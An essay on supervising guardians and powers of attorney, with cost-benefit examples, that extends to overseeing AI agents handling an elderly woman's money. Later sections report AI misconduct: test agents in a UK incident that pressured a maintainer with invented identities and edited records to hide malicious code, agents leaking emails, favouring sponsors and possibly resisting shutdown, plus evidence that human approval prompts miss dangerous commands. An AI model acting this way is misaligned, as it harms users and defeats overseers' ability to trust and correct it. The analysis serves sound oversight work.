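The *Scan of the Guardianship Abuse and Fraud Data Landscape* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with experts in 16 states. In one state, courts mark a guardianship "closed" when the judge appoints a guardian, even though the court's duty to monitor is just beginning, because the state rates judges on how quickly they dispose of cases. The National Center for State Courts recommends a separate label for such cases, but only one of the 16 states had adopted it. A follow-up survey went to more than 200 people, of whom 34 answered any questions and 17 finished.

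None of the state experts could collect information on confirmed abuse by guardians, according to the *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud, Full Report* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023). Most courts also could not easily count the guardians they had removed for cause or those whom prosecutors had charged.

If somebody did count the known thefts, guardians would probably look worse than they are, because courts have more ways of catching them. In an invented example, 2% of guardians and 2% of agents steal, but half of the guardians' thefts are discovered and only a tenth of the agents'. The known rates would be 1% for guardians and 0.2% for agents, so supervision would appear to make people five times as likely to steal.

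Teaster and colleagues also reviewed more than a decade of news stories, and they report that financial exploitation is more likely to occur through powers of attorney than through guardianship. News stories can't establish this, though it may be true. Suppose there were 50 stories about thefts under 10 million powers of attorney and 10 stories about thefts under 1.3 million guardianships. Powers of attorney would have five times as many stories but a lower rate, at five per million compared with nearly eight per million for guardianships. (Only the 1.3 million is a real estimate.) The researchers warn that press accounts don't show how common abuse by guardians is.

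Some interviewees said most of the potential fraud cases investigated involved family guardians. Since most guardians are relatives, that doesn't show that relatives are more dishonest than professionals.

Even perfect detection wouldn't make the two groups comparable, because different families end up in them. A calm family with a power of attorney may never see a judge. A case is more likely to reach court if relatives are fighting, if somebody already suspects theft, or if the adult has no friend or relative to name as an agent. This invented example shows how much that can matter:

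| | POA agents | Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Share from calm families | 80% | 40% |
| Share from troubled families | 20% | 60% |
| Yearly chance of theft in a calm family | 1% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of theft in a troubled family | 6% | 3% |
| **Overall chance of theft** | **2%** | **2%** |

Supervision halves theft in both kinds of family, but the overall theft rate is the same with and without it. A researcher who saw only the overall rates, in the bottom row, would conclude that supervision has no effect.

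Selection could also make supervision look better than it is. A son who plans to steal would rather have a power of attorney than a guardianship, and a judge may refuse to appoint someone with a record of fraud. So we couldn't even tell reliably from the raw rates whether supervision helps.

A randomized trial could answer the question. A state that can't audit every conservator could randomly assign 1,000 to yearly audits and another 1,000 to ordinary review. After three years, auditors would examine both groups' accounts equally closely. If yearly audits reduced the annual chance of a first theft from 3% to 2%, about 59 conservators in the audited group would have stolen, compared with 87 in the other. That difference would probably be large enough to distinguish from chance. The trial would provide the kind of evidence that Brown found courts lacked in 2011.

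### Two closer comparisons

Social Security's representative payee program comes closer to a test of mass reporting, because it has millions of payees and the agency's main tool for discovering misuse was an annual accounting form. However, payees have less power than guardians, and the people they serve keep their civil rights.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007) examined how well the program worked. More than 5.3 million payees were handling almost $4 billion a month for over 7 million people, more than half of them children. The Social Security Administration officially put misuse at less than 0.01%.

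That figure was low partly because agency staff often replaced a suspected payee without investigating and recorded only that they had found a "more suitable payee". The agency caught nobody through the form itself. It didn't require payees to account carefully for each category of spending, as long as the total was about equal to the benefits received, or higher. Daniel could have put $9,000 under the wrong heading on that form too.

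The agency's inspector general also audited small random samples of payees and found no misuse. This was weak evidence, because if one payee in 500 misuses benefits, even a flawless auditor who picks 100 at random will find no misuse 82% of the time.

To find misuse, the council's committee scored payees on characteristics it expected misusers to have, then sent an auditor and a social scientist to interview some of those who scored high. Of 76 payees, 16 had misused benefits. The team suspected another 17 but didn't have enough information to be sure.

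The National Research Council estimated that about 7,000 of the more than 40,000 payees with many of the same suspicious characteristics were misusers. That is 0.2% of the 3.5 million payees in its study population, at least 20 times the official rate. The estimate relies on only 76 interviews and leaves out misusers who didn't have these characteristics.

Rates for the same program were therefore under 0.01%, about 0.2% and 21%, depending on who checked and which payees they selected. Comparing a rate for guardians with a rate for POA agents could mislead in the same way, on a larger scale.

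The committee also found that most payees did their job well. About 86% said they were in touch with the beneficiary at least weekly, and almost 95% of beneficiaries said they were satisfied, though these may include some whose payee was stealing without their knowledge. The committee called the monitoring process an expensive "empty threat", because payees could easily learn that plausible answers on the form would satisfy the agency.

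The *Strengthening Protections for Social Security Beneficiaries Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2018) stopped requiring the annual accounting from certain relatives:

- spouses
- parents of a disabled beneficiary, if they live in the same household
- parents or legal guardians of a child, if they live in the same household

If Daniel were Ruth's payee, he would still have to file, since an adult son isn't on the list. Exempt relatives still get some supervision. The same act requires on-site reviews of payees whom the agency selects for their risk of misuse, including relatives who live with the beneficiary. It also set aside at least $25 million a year nationally for reviews by protection and advocacy systems, the organizations in each state that defend the rights of people with disabilities. These reviewers can see records and meet the beneficiaries. Spread over the 7 million people with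 payees in 2007, $25 million is about $3.60 each. That is far too little to visit everyone, but the total could pay for a fair number of visits to risky payees.

In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian deals with both supervised and unsupervised arrangements. It reviews annual reports from deputies, the court-appointed equivalent of guardians, but mostly looks at attorneys, the people who hold powers of attorney, only after somebody raises a concern. In March 2026, there were about 64,500 deputyships and 10.6 million registered powers of attorney. In the year to March 2026, the office received 13,183 concerns about attorneys and deputies together and accepted 3,645 for investigation. Investigations took 198 working days on average, against a target of 70, and 13% led to court action. Even if all the accepted concerns had been about attorneys, that would be one for every 2,900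 registered powers. This isn't a rate of abuse, because many of those powers probably belong to healthy people whose attorneys have never used them. The office charges more to register a power of attorney than the work costs, and it uses some of the extra money to subsidize the supervision of deputies.

### The break-even estate

Nobody knows the real rates, so the following calculation uses invented ones. Someone managing another person's money without supervision has a 3% chance each year of committing a serious theft. Supervision reduces that to 2%. A serious theft takes 40% of the estate.

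Ruth has $200,000 in savings, and a serious theft would cost her $80,000. Her expected loss is $2,400 a year without supervision and $1,600 with it, so supervision saves her $800 a year. For someone with $1 million, it would save $4,000 a year.

If supervision costs $2,000 a year, it is a bad deal for Ruth and a good one for the millionaire. The estate at which the saving equals the cost is:

> break-even estate = yearly cost ÷ (reduction in the chance of theft × share of the estate taken)

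Here that is $2,000 ÷ (0.01 × 0.4), or $500,000. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, Ruth's yearly costs are:

| | With supervision | Without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $250 | $0 |
| Bonding | $1,750 | $0 |
| Remaining loss | $1,600 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | **$3,600** | **$2,400** |

This is the right comparison for a judge who has already appointed Daniel, because the petition has already been paid for. If Ruth were still well and deciding whether to sign a power of attorney, she should also count the extra $3,424 it costs to set up a guardianship. Spread over eight years, that adds $428 a year and raises the break-even estate to about $607,000.

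A 3% yearly chance of serious theft may sound low, but it means that about 22% of unsupervised agents would steal on that scale within eight years. That seems pessimistic, even though Minnesota's auditors had serious concerns (not all about theft) in roughly one account in ten. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a lot:

| What changes | Yearly saving for Ruth | Break-even estate |
|---|---|---|
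| Nothing | $800 | $500,000 |
| Theft is rarer (0.3% falls to 0.2%) | $80 | $5 million |
| The agent is riskier (6% falls to 4%) | $1,600 | $250,000 |
| Supervision catches theft sooner, so a thief takes 20% instead of 40% | $1,600 | $250,000 |
| It catches theft sooner and also deters more people (3% falls to 1.5%) | $1,800 | $222,000 |
| A bond repays three-quarters of what a supervised guardian steals | $2,000 | $200,000 |
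| Supervision has no effect on theft | $0 | none is large enough |

Detecting theft early can matter as much as preventing it. If Daniel takes $9,000 a year from Ruth, an auditor who finds the first payment saves her all the later ones. Supervision then changes both the chance of a theft and its size, which complicates the calculation, but the comparison is still between the expected loss with supervision and the expected loss without it.

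Deterrence is harder to estimate, because when a guardian doesn't steal, there is no evidence of whether supervision was the reason. It probably depends more on what guardians believe about the court than on what the court does. New guardians may be careful because they assume somebody reads the accounts, then become less careful after a few years without questions.

The bond makes the largest difference in the table. A calculation that includes the $1,150 a year Ruth pays for a bond should also include what the bond pays her after a theft. Bond companies paid about three-quarters of the stolen money in the District of Columbia case that GAO investigated. If Ruth's bond paid the same share, supervision would just cover its cost on an estate the size of hers.

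Counting the payout matters even more for large estates, because the premium rises with the size of the bond. With $500,000 in savings, Ruth would pay a premium of $2,650 instead of $1,150, bringing the cost of supervision to $3,500 a year. The first calculation assumed that this cost stayed at $2,000, so she wouldn't break even at $500,000 without a payout. If the payout is counted, supervision would save her $5,000 a year at a cost of $3,500.

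Bond companies may also have the best information about how often conservators steal, since a company that guessed badly would lose money. If the chance of theft is 2% a year and the bond repays $60,000 per theft, the company would pay out an average of $1,200 a year, slightly more than the invented premium of $1,150. If real companies charge about that much and make a profit, either claims are less common than the example assumes or the companies recover much of the money from the thieves. Courts could ask the companies for their claims records.

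Restricting the account might be better still. If the judge locks up $150,000 of Ruth's savings, Daniel can steal at most the remaining $50,000, so the expected loss under supervision falls to $1,000 a year. The smaller bond reduces the yearly cost to $1,250. Ruth would be paying $1,250 to save $1,400, even if the bond never repaid anything. (She could lose that narrow advantage if Daniel has to hire a lawyer every time he needs money released.)

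### If nobody reads the reports

Of the $2,000 a year, $1,750 goes on the bond and on preparing the accounting. Ruth's estate pays that whether or not anyone at the court reads the accounting. If nobody does and Daniel knows it, his chance of stealing may go back to 3%. The estate would then be paying $1,750 a year for an unread accounting and a bond that helps only if somebody outside the court discovers the theft.

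Reading the accounting costs the court about $250 more. If reading it is what reduces the chance of theft from 3% to 2%, the $250 saves Ruth $800 and breaks even on an estate of only $62,500. Requiring an accounting and then not reading it is therefore a poor use of money, because the estate has already paid for the expensive part. A court that can't afford to read every accounting could read a random selection, as long as guardians don't know in advance whose it will read. Otherwise it should consider excusing the guardians whose accountings it will never read, as Congress did with some payees.

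An accountant could supervise Daniel instead of a court. Under the clause Ruth might have added to her power of attorney, half-yearly reviews would cost about $600 a year after the first year. If they reduced theft as much as court supervision does, they would break even at $150,000, so they would be worth it for Ruth. The accountant would probably reduce theft less, because she can't order Daniel to repay anything. But Ruth would still break even if the reviews cut the chance of theft by three-quarters of a percentage point instead of a full one.

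### What has no price

The calculation covers only money. A court visitor who finds that Ruth has no food in the house may save her life, but the calculation would not count that benefit. Supervision can also lead a court to end a guardianship that somebody no longer needs. Leaving these benefits out makes supervision look worse than it is, especially for people who have almost no property.

Some harms are also missing, including Ruth's loss of rights and the humiliation of having strangers examine her spending. But she loses her rights because a guardian is appointed, not because the court checks on the guardian. Once Ruth has a guardian, reducing the court's supervision doesn't restore any of her rights and leaves her with less protection from the person who now exercises them.

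Extra paperwork may also discourage people from becoming guardians, as court officials told Teaster and colleagues. If a careful daughter refuses the job because of the forms, her mother may get a stranger with 80 other clients, or no guardian at all. Even a well-designed trial could miss this effect, because it would include only people who had agreed to serve.

The most serious omission is that losing the same share of savings can do more harm to a poor person than to a rich one. Suppose a man has $40,000 in savings. Under the original assumptions, supervising his guardian saves him $160 a year and costs $2,000, so it isn't worth the expense. But a theft of $16,000 might end his home care and send him to a nursing home, while someone with $1 million could lose $400,000 and still pay her bills.

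That is a good reason to protect him, but it doesn't justify charging him for it, since a $2,000 fee would also hurt him far more than it would hurt the millionaire. If taxpayers pay the $250 to check his accounts, and we count each dollar he loses as twice as important as a dollar of theirs, the check is worth $320, but a court that audits only large estates would never make it.

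## Setting the oversight of AI agents that act for other people

Daniel could hand part of his work for Ruth to an AI agent. With access to her bank account, it could pay her aides, reorder her prescriptions and dispute an electricity bill while he was at his job. Somebody would have to decide how much it may spend, when it must ask first and who checks what it did. A judge makes similar decisions about a conservator, but the user or the company that sells the software usually makes them for an AI agent.

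Existing law gives little guidance on how to oversee AI agents that act for other people. According to *Loyal Agent Evals*, a framework for testing AI agents against legal standards, the law doesn't settle whether these agents owe fiduciary duties. Standard consumer terms generally leave the user with the risk of relying on the software.

### What legal scholars make of the comparison

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) examines AI agents using both agency law and the economics of Jensen and Meckling. He imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, how often it must report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. A power of attorney can leave similar gaps, and agency law has rules for filling them.

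Kolt doesn't ask courts to apply those rules directly to software, and he doubts that the usual ways of enforcing them would work. Bonuses and penalties depend on an agent caring about money, reputation or freedom. They are also meant to correct an agent's motives, but an AI agent that gives a customer the wrong information about a company's policies may simply be bad at the job.

Ordinary agency law also assumes that the principal can supervise her agent. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which says that a principal's right of control presupposes that she "retains the capacity throughout the relationship to assess the agent's performance". She must also remain able to give instructions and to revoke the agent's authority. Most people who use AI agents can do all of this, but Ruth can't.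 The durable power of attorney exists because the ordinary rule failed people like her.

Some scholars are optimistic about the comparison. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes adding lessons from agency law to the training developers already use to shape their models' behavior. Desai (2026) argues that modern software engineering already addresses several of the concerns about AI agents, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines human agents. For instance, a bank's server can refuse a $9,000 payment no matter how good a reason the agent gives.

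In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that agency law presupposes one principal and one agent, while several companies shape what an AI agent does: one trains the model, another may host it, and a third wraps it in a product. Any of them can have interests that conflict with the user's. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. AI agents can also serve the wrong person without anyone paying for that result. In another study, they disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information to someone who wasn't their owner but said the request was urgent.

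Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law lacks adequate tools for these hidden principals but would adapt the law instead of abandoning it. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) would make the companies fiduciaries, including the model's developer and the business that turns it into a product. They would have to act in the user's best interest within the task she delegated.

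The comparison seems most useful if the company is treated as the fiduciary. When a secretary forged checks on a client's account in the District of Columbia, the court ordered the lawyer who had employed her to make restitution. If the company is the fiduciary, the AI agent is more like the secretary, and nobody has to decide whether software can be loyal. But the proposal may not become law. An earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries" influenced academic debate but never took hold in law, as Marks recounts in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) adds that this whole discussion relies on common law and leaves out other legal systems, such as civil law.

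### How an AI agent differs from Daniel

An AI agent with Ruth's bank login has broad authority, and the person who gave it that authority isn't watching. If Daniel relies on the agent's weekly summary, he is in the same position as a clerk relying on a conservator's accounting. He can't tell from the summary alone whether "Paid the aides, $540" is true or whether the money went to somebody else.

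But the agent can also produce a detailed record automatically, as Kolt points out. Ruth's conservator might pay an accountant $600 a year to reconstruct what the software could log at almost no cost. The log is most useful where it records actions, such as the amount, payee and time of each payment. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, and there may be far too much of it to read.

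Suspending an AI agent is usually easier too. A Nebraska lawyer needed three months to get a replacement guardian appointed for her client, while a bank can cancel an AI agent's access in seconds. Daniel can then pay the bills himself until he finds another product. Stopping a system can still be disruptive when a lot depends on it, and Kolt warns that some agents may be able to resist shutdown.

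A conservator who steals usually needs months to empty an account, so a yearly accounting has some chance of catching him partway. An AI agent could empty the account within hours, which makes it harder for a supervisor to catch the theft in time.

An AI agent's mistakes can also spread much further than a guardian's. The Nebraska guardian had nominations for 42 people, while a faulty update to a popular AI agent could affect every customer on the same day, including those whose agent had worked perfectly for years.

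The other big difference is punishment. Much of the value of auditing Daniel comes from his fear of being caught, but an AI agent has no savings to lose and can't go to prison. Kolt argues that giving it something to lose might backfire, because an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user. Penalties should instead be aimed at the company that sells the agent, which can lose money and customers.

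Most users of AI agents, unlike most people under guardianship, are competent adults who can object when they notice something wrong. That is a good reason for lighter oversight, but some harms are hard for anyone to notice. ZwillGen, a law firm, observes that loyalty is harder than accuracy to audit by reviewing outcomes. Suppose an AI agent chooses a home care agency for Ruth because the agency pays the software company a commission. The aides turn up, the rate is normal and the log is accurate, so nobody will find the problem without asking who pays the software company.

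### What users approve when the software asks

The obvious safeguard is to make the AI agent ask before it acts. The best evidence on whether this works comes from programmers who use Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software and can ask for permission before it runs a command. They approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

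The 97% doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. So Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, ran an experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

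Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers had refused six of the commands it let through. The check and the testers together would have stopped 943, so adding human review would have raised the share of commands stopped in this experiment by about half a percentage point.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to like this result, because it was about to make the automatic check its default. The testers had no projects of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve about 59% of dangerous commands.

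Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but a programmer also has more reason to read one plan than the fiftieth command. An AI agent will probably get more of Daniel's attention by asking him to approve a monthly budget for Ruth than by asking about every grocery purchase.

Frequent permission requests also lead programmers to turn the requests off, even though they know better than most people what a bad command can do. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An earlier Anthropic study, described by The Decoder, found that new users let the software approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

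A log showing that Daniel clicked "approve" 600 times would be weak evidence of close supervision, although it would look convincing. It would be about as informative as the annual reports that Texas courts approved even though the co-guardians had not visited in 31 years.

### The UK test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had targeted real people and organizations during one of its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

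The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network. In the worst case, one of them instead tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

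The results varied by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the last row isn't very reassuring, because those five models had about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about 13% of the time.

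The test can't show that one in 12 AI agents will do something similar when booking a flight. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open internet access. The task was difficult, and in some runs faulty instructions made the agent believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended scope. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional. It says the configurations it tested aren't commercially available, and it found no clear indication of similar behavior outside testing.

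In this test, noticing the behavior took much longer than stopping it. The behavior began on July 25. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this evaluation as it ran, and nobody noticed until July 28, when general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

The edited activity is also a reason to be wary of records. An AI agent may hide evidence simply to finish its task, even if it doesn't fear prison.

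### From court controls to settings

The table turns the controls on a conservator into settings for an AI agent that pays Ruth's bills. She spends about $1,000 a week, and her largest regular payment is $540 to the aides' agency. The limits in the table are only examples.

| Control on a conservator | Setting for Ruth's AI agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted account | The bank refuses payments above $600, or above $1,500 in a week | Bad payments within the limits |
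| Judge's permission to sell the house | A named person confirms gifts, new payees and anything irreversible | The person confirms without reading |
| Inventory and accountings | The bank sends its own records to somebody outside the household | A normal-looking payment for the wrong thing |
| Audit | A reviewer checks every large payment and a random sample of the rest | A few bad payments fall outside the sample |
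| Court visitor | Someone visits Ruth and checks that the food and the aides arrive | Harm between visits |
| Suspension | One call cancels the agent's access, and the bank keeps paying regular bills | Money that has already gone |
| Bond | The provider repays losses and carries insurance | Losses that nobody discovers |

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, recommends similar measures for AI systems that might one day manage companies: duties set by contract, the owner's approval for specific matters, close monitoring and a power to remove the system.

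Several companies are building the technical parts of this oversight. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what a user has authorized in a digitally signed "mandate". One kind of mandate sets conditions for purchases made while the user is away, and another records the user's approval of a specific shopping cart. The conditions can include a price limit and whether the purchase must be refundable, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). If the user disputes a purchase, the mandate and receipt can serve as evidence.

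A mandate is good evidence of what Daniel authorized, but not of whether he thought about it. It also doesn't show whether a purchase within the limits was sensible. If Daniel allows up to $600 for groceries, an agent that buys $580 of frozen shrimp has complied with the mandate.

The total limit needs as much care as the limit on each payment. Two copies of an agent could each see $100 left in the weekly budget and both spend it. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money against both limits before a payment goes through.

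The bank's records also have to show who acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how many AI agents log in as the user, so outside services can't tell the two apart. After a suspicious payment from Ruth's account, the bank might not know whether Ruth, Daniel or the software made it. The proposed remedy is a digital credential that names both the user and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that the business dealing with the agent should be able to verify its permissions.

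According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), canceling that credential should also stop any queued payments. The paper recommends separate permission for each task and a log that the user can read. Ruth can't make sense of a log, so somebody else needs a copy, but giving it to Daniel wouldn't protect her if he is the one taking her money.

Software can do some of the reading. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that negotiate for people, turns legal duties into events that a program can look for in a log. The duty of loyalty, for instance, becomes a rule that the agent must never commit its principal to terms worse than her current limit. This works when someone has stated the limit as a number. A program can't detect from a log that Ruth has stopped eating the food the agent orders, so the visitor stays on the list.

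### Who pays when it goes wrong

In GAO's cases, victims recovered a large share of their losses only when an insurer or a bond company had promised to pay. An AI agent has no money, so someone else has to promise to cover the losses it causes.

Kolt suggests looking at who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to repair it. Both criteria usually point to the provider, which knows the results of its own safety tests, can change the software for everyone, and can buy insurance. Daniel can do little more than lower a spending limit. The consumer terms that put the risk on users therefore assign it to the wrong party, at least for losses from faulty software.

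One reasonable objection to making providers pay for every bad purchase is that they may refuse to serve people like Ruth or charge them more. Kolt raises a related concern that if the law held specialized agents to a higher standard than general ones, as it does with human experts, the richest companies might avoid making them and leave the work to firms with fewer resources. Another objection is that if Daniel told the agent to pay his own credit card bill, he should repay the money, since the agent did what he asked.

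A sensible compromise would make the provider pay when the agent exceeds its limits or malfunctions, up to a stated sum that insurance covers. Ruth would bear any loss above that sum, as she would with a bond. The insurer would also have a reason to find out how often the product fails.

### Checking one payment in twenty

Suppose the AI agent makes 600 payments a year for Ruth and each one has a 5% chance of review. The reviewer would look at about 30. At five minutes each, that takes two and a half hours.

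If some of the payments are bad, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is:

> 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of bad payments

The chance that the reviewer sees at least one bad payment is 40% if there are 10 and 92% if there are 50. But she may not recognize a bad payment when she sees it. If she recognizes only half of those she sees, each bad payment has a 2.5% chance of being caught, and 0.95 in the formula becomes 0.975. The last column of the table assumes that she recognizes 13.6% of the bad payments she sees, the rate at which Anthropic's testers recognized dangerous commands.

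| Bad payments | At least one reviewed | At least one caught, if she recognizes half | At least one caught, if she recognizes 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 7% |
| 18 | 60% | 37% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 29% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for someone who only reviews payments, but improving her judgment can matter as much as enlarging the sample. A reviewer who recognizes every bad payment in a 5% sample does as well as one who recognizes half of those in a 10% sample.

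Random sampling offers almost no protection against a single large improper payment. If the agent sends $9,000 to a stranger, there is a 95% chance that nobody reviews the payment, and even if somebody does, the money may already be gone. A person should therefore approve every large payment before it leaves the account. There would be few of these payments, so the person would be more likely to read each one.

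A spending cap makes sampling more effective. If normal spending is $1,000 a week, a $1,500 weekly limit leaves about $500 for bad payments. Losing $9,000 would then take 18 payments over 18 weeks, and the chance of catching at least one would rise from 2.5% to 37% if the reviewer recognizes half of the bad payments sampled. The cap doesn't prevent the loss, but it gives Ruth more time and the reviewer more chances to catch it. Someone who took $500 every week could still take $26,000 in a year.

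Providers have an advantage over courts because they can find a shared fault by sampling payments across many customers. Suppose a fault causes one bad payment for each of 10,000 customers. Someone who reviews 5% of the payments in Ruth's account alone has a 5% chance of seeing her bad one. A provider that samples 5% of all payments would see about 500 of the bad ones. If the fault is obvious, the provider should find it quickly and can fix it for everyone. If the bad payments look normal, though, the reviewers may miss all 500.

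### What the audit laws examine

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a set amount of computing power. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. California's and New York's laws on such developers do not require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

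Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state Senate, an auditor examines whether a developer has complied with the act, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, and whether its internal controls are adequate. The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids the developer to make the auditor's fee depend on the results. Similar rules could help courts that let conservators write their own invoices.

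But nobody has to audit the payments an AI agent makes for a particular customer. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight can count, but at $9,000 a victim, the model would have to steal from more than 111,000 people in one incident to reach the threshold. An audit could therefore find the developer fully compliant even if its agent had emptied Ruth's account that year.

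Ruth couldn't sue under the act either. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This design is reasonable for a law about disasters, but it leaves the ordinary supervision of AI agents to others.

A bill in Congress is closer to what Ruth needs. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It covers AI agents that act for customers on large online platforms. His office summarized a draft in June (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Under that draft, an agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or depart from the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.

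A Senate bill would require providers of AI agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission and their agents to keep records in real time, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*. A platform could refuse an agent if its provider hadn't registered or its user had withdrawn consent. Unlike the Illinois audit, these rules concern how an agent treats individual users, but they would still depend on somebody reading the records.

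### How closely to watch

For small tasks that are easy to reverse, light oversight is better. Suppose an AI agent orders groceries for a competent adult, and one order in 200 goes wrong at a cost of $20. The average loss is 10 cents an order. If she values her time at $20 an hour, spending 30 seconds checking each order costs her about 17 cents, which is more than she would save even if she caught every mistake. She would do better to set a spending limit and ask for a refund when an order goes wrong.

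Heavy supervision can also make people less safe. If the agent asks about everything, many users will stop reading the requests, and some will turn them off. Daniel might give up on a carefully restricted agent and give Ruth's password to an unrestricted one.

Firm supervision is most justified when the user can't notice harm. Ruth may not realize that her groceries have stopped or that $500 leaves her account every Friday, so asking her to approve payments would only create the appearance of consent. She needs fixed limits, a reviewer outside the household and someone who sees her in person. A healthy 40-year-old may need some of the same protection when an AI agent chooses her pension or insurance, because she might not discover a bad choice for 20 years.

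The size of a payment is therefore only a rough guide to how much supervision it needs. A refundable $800 airline ticket may need less than a $40 change to Ruth's prescriptions. A better test is whether somebody would notice a mistake in time to undo it. If nobody would, the agent should first have to get permission from a person who understands the decision and isn't answering 50 other requests that day.

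Someone also has to decide who can change the settings. If Daniel can raise the weekly limit, remove the reviewer and approve new payees alone, the controls protect Ruth from the software but not from her son. An obedient AI agent would pay his $9,000 credit card bill if he asked. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* reports that some scholars want agents to refuse illegal instructions, even from their own principals. That might help if the agent could recognize the theft, but Daniel could tell it that the card was for his mother's groceries. It would be safer to require a second person, such as Ruth's sister or her accountant, to agree before anyone loosens the controls.
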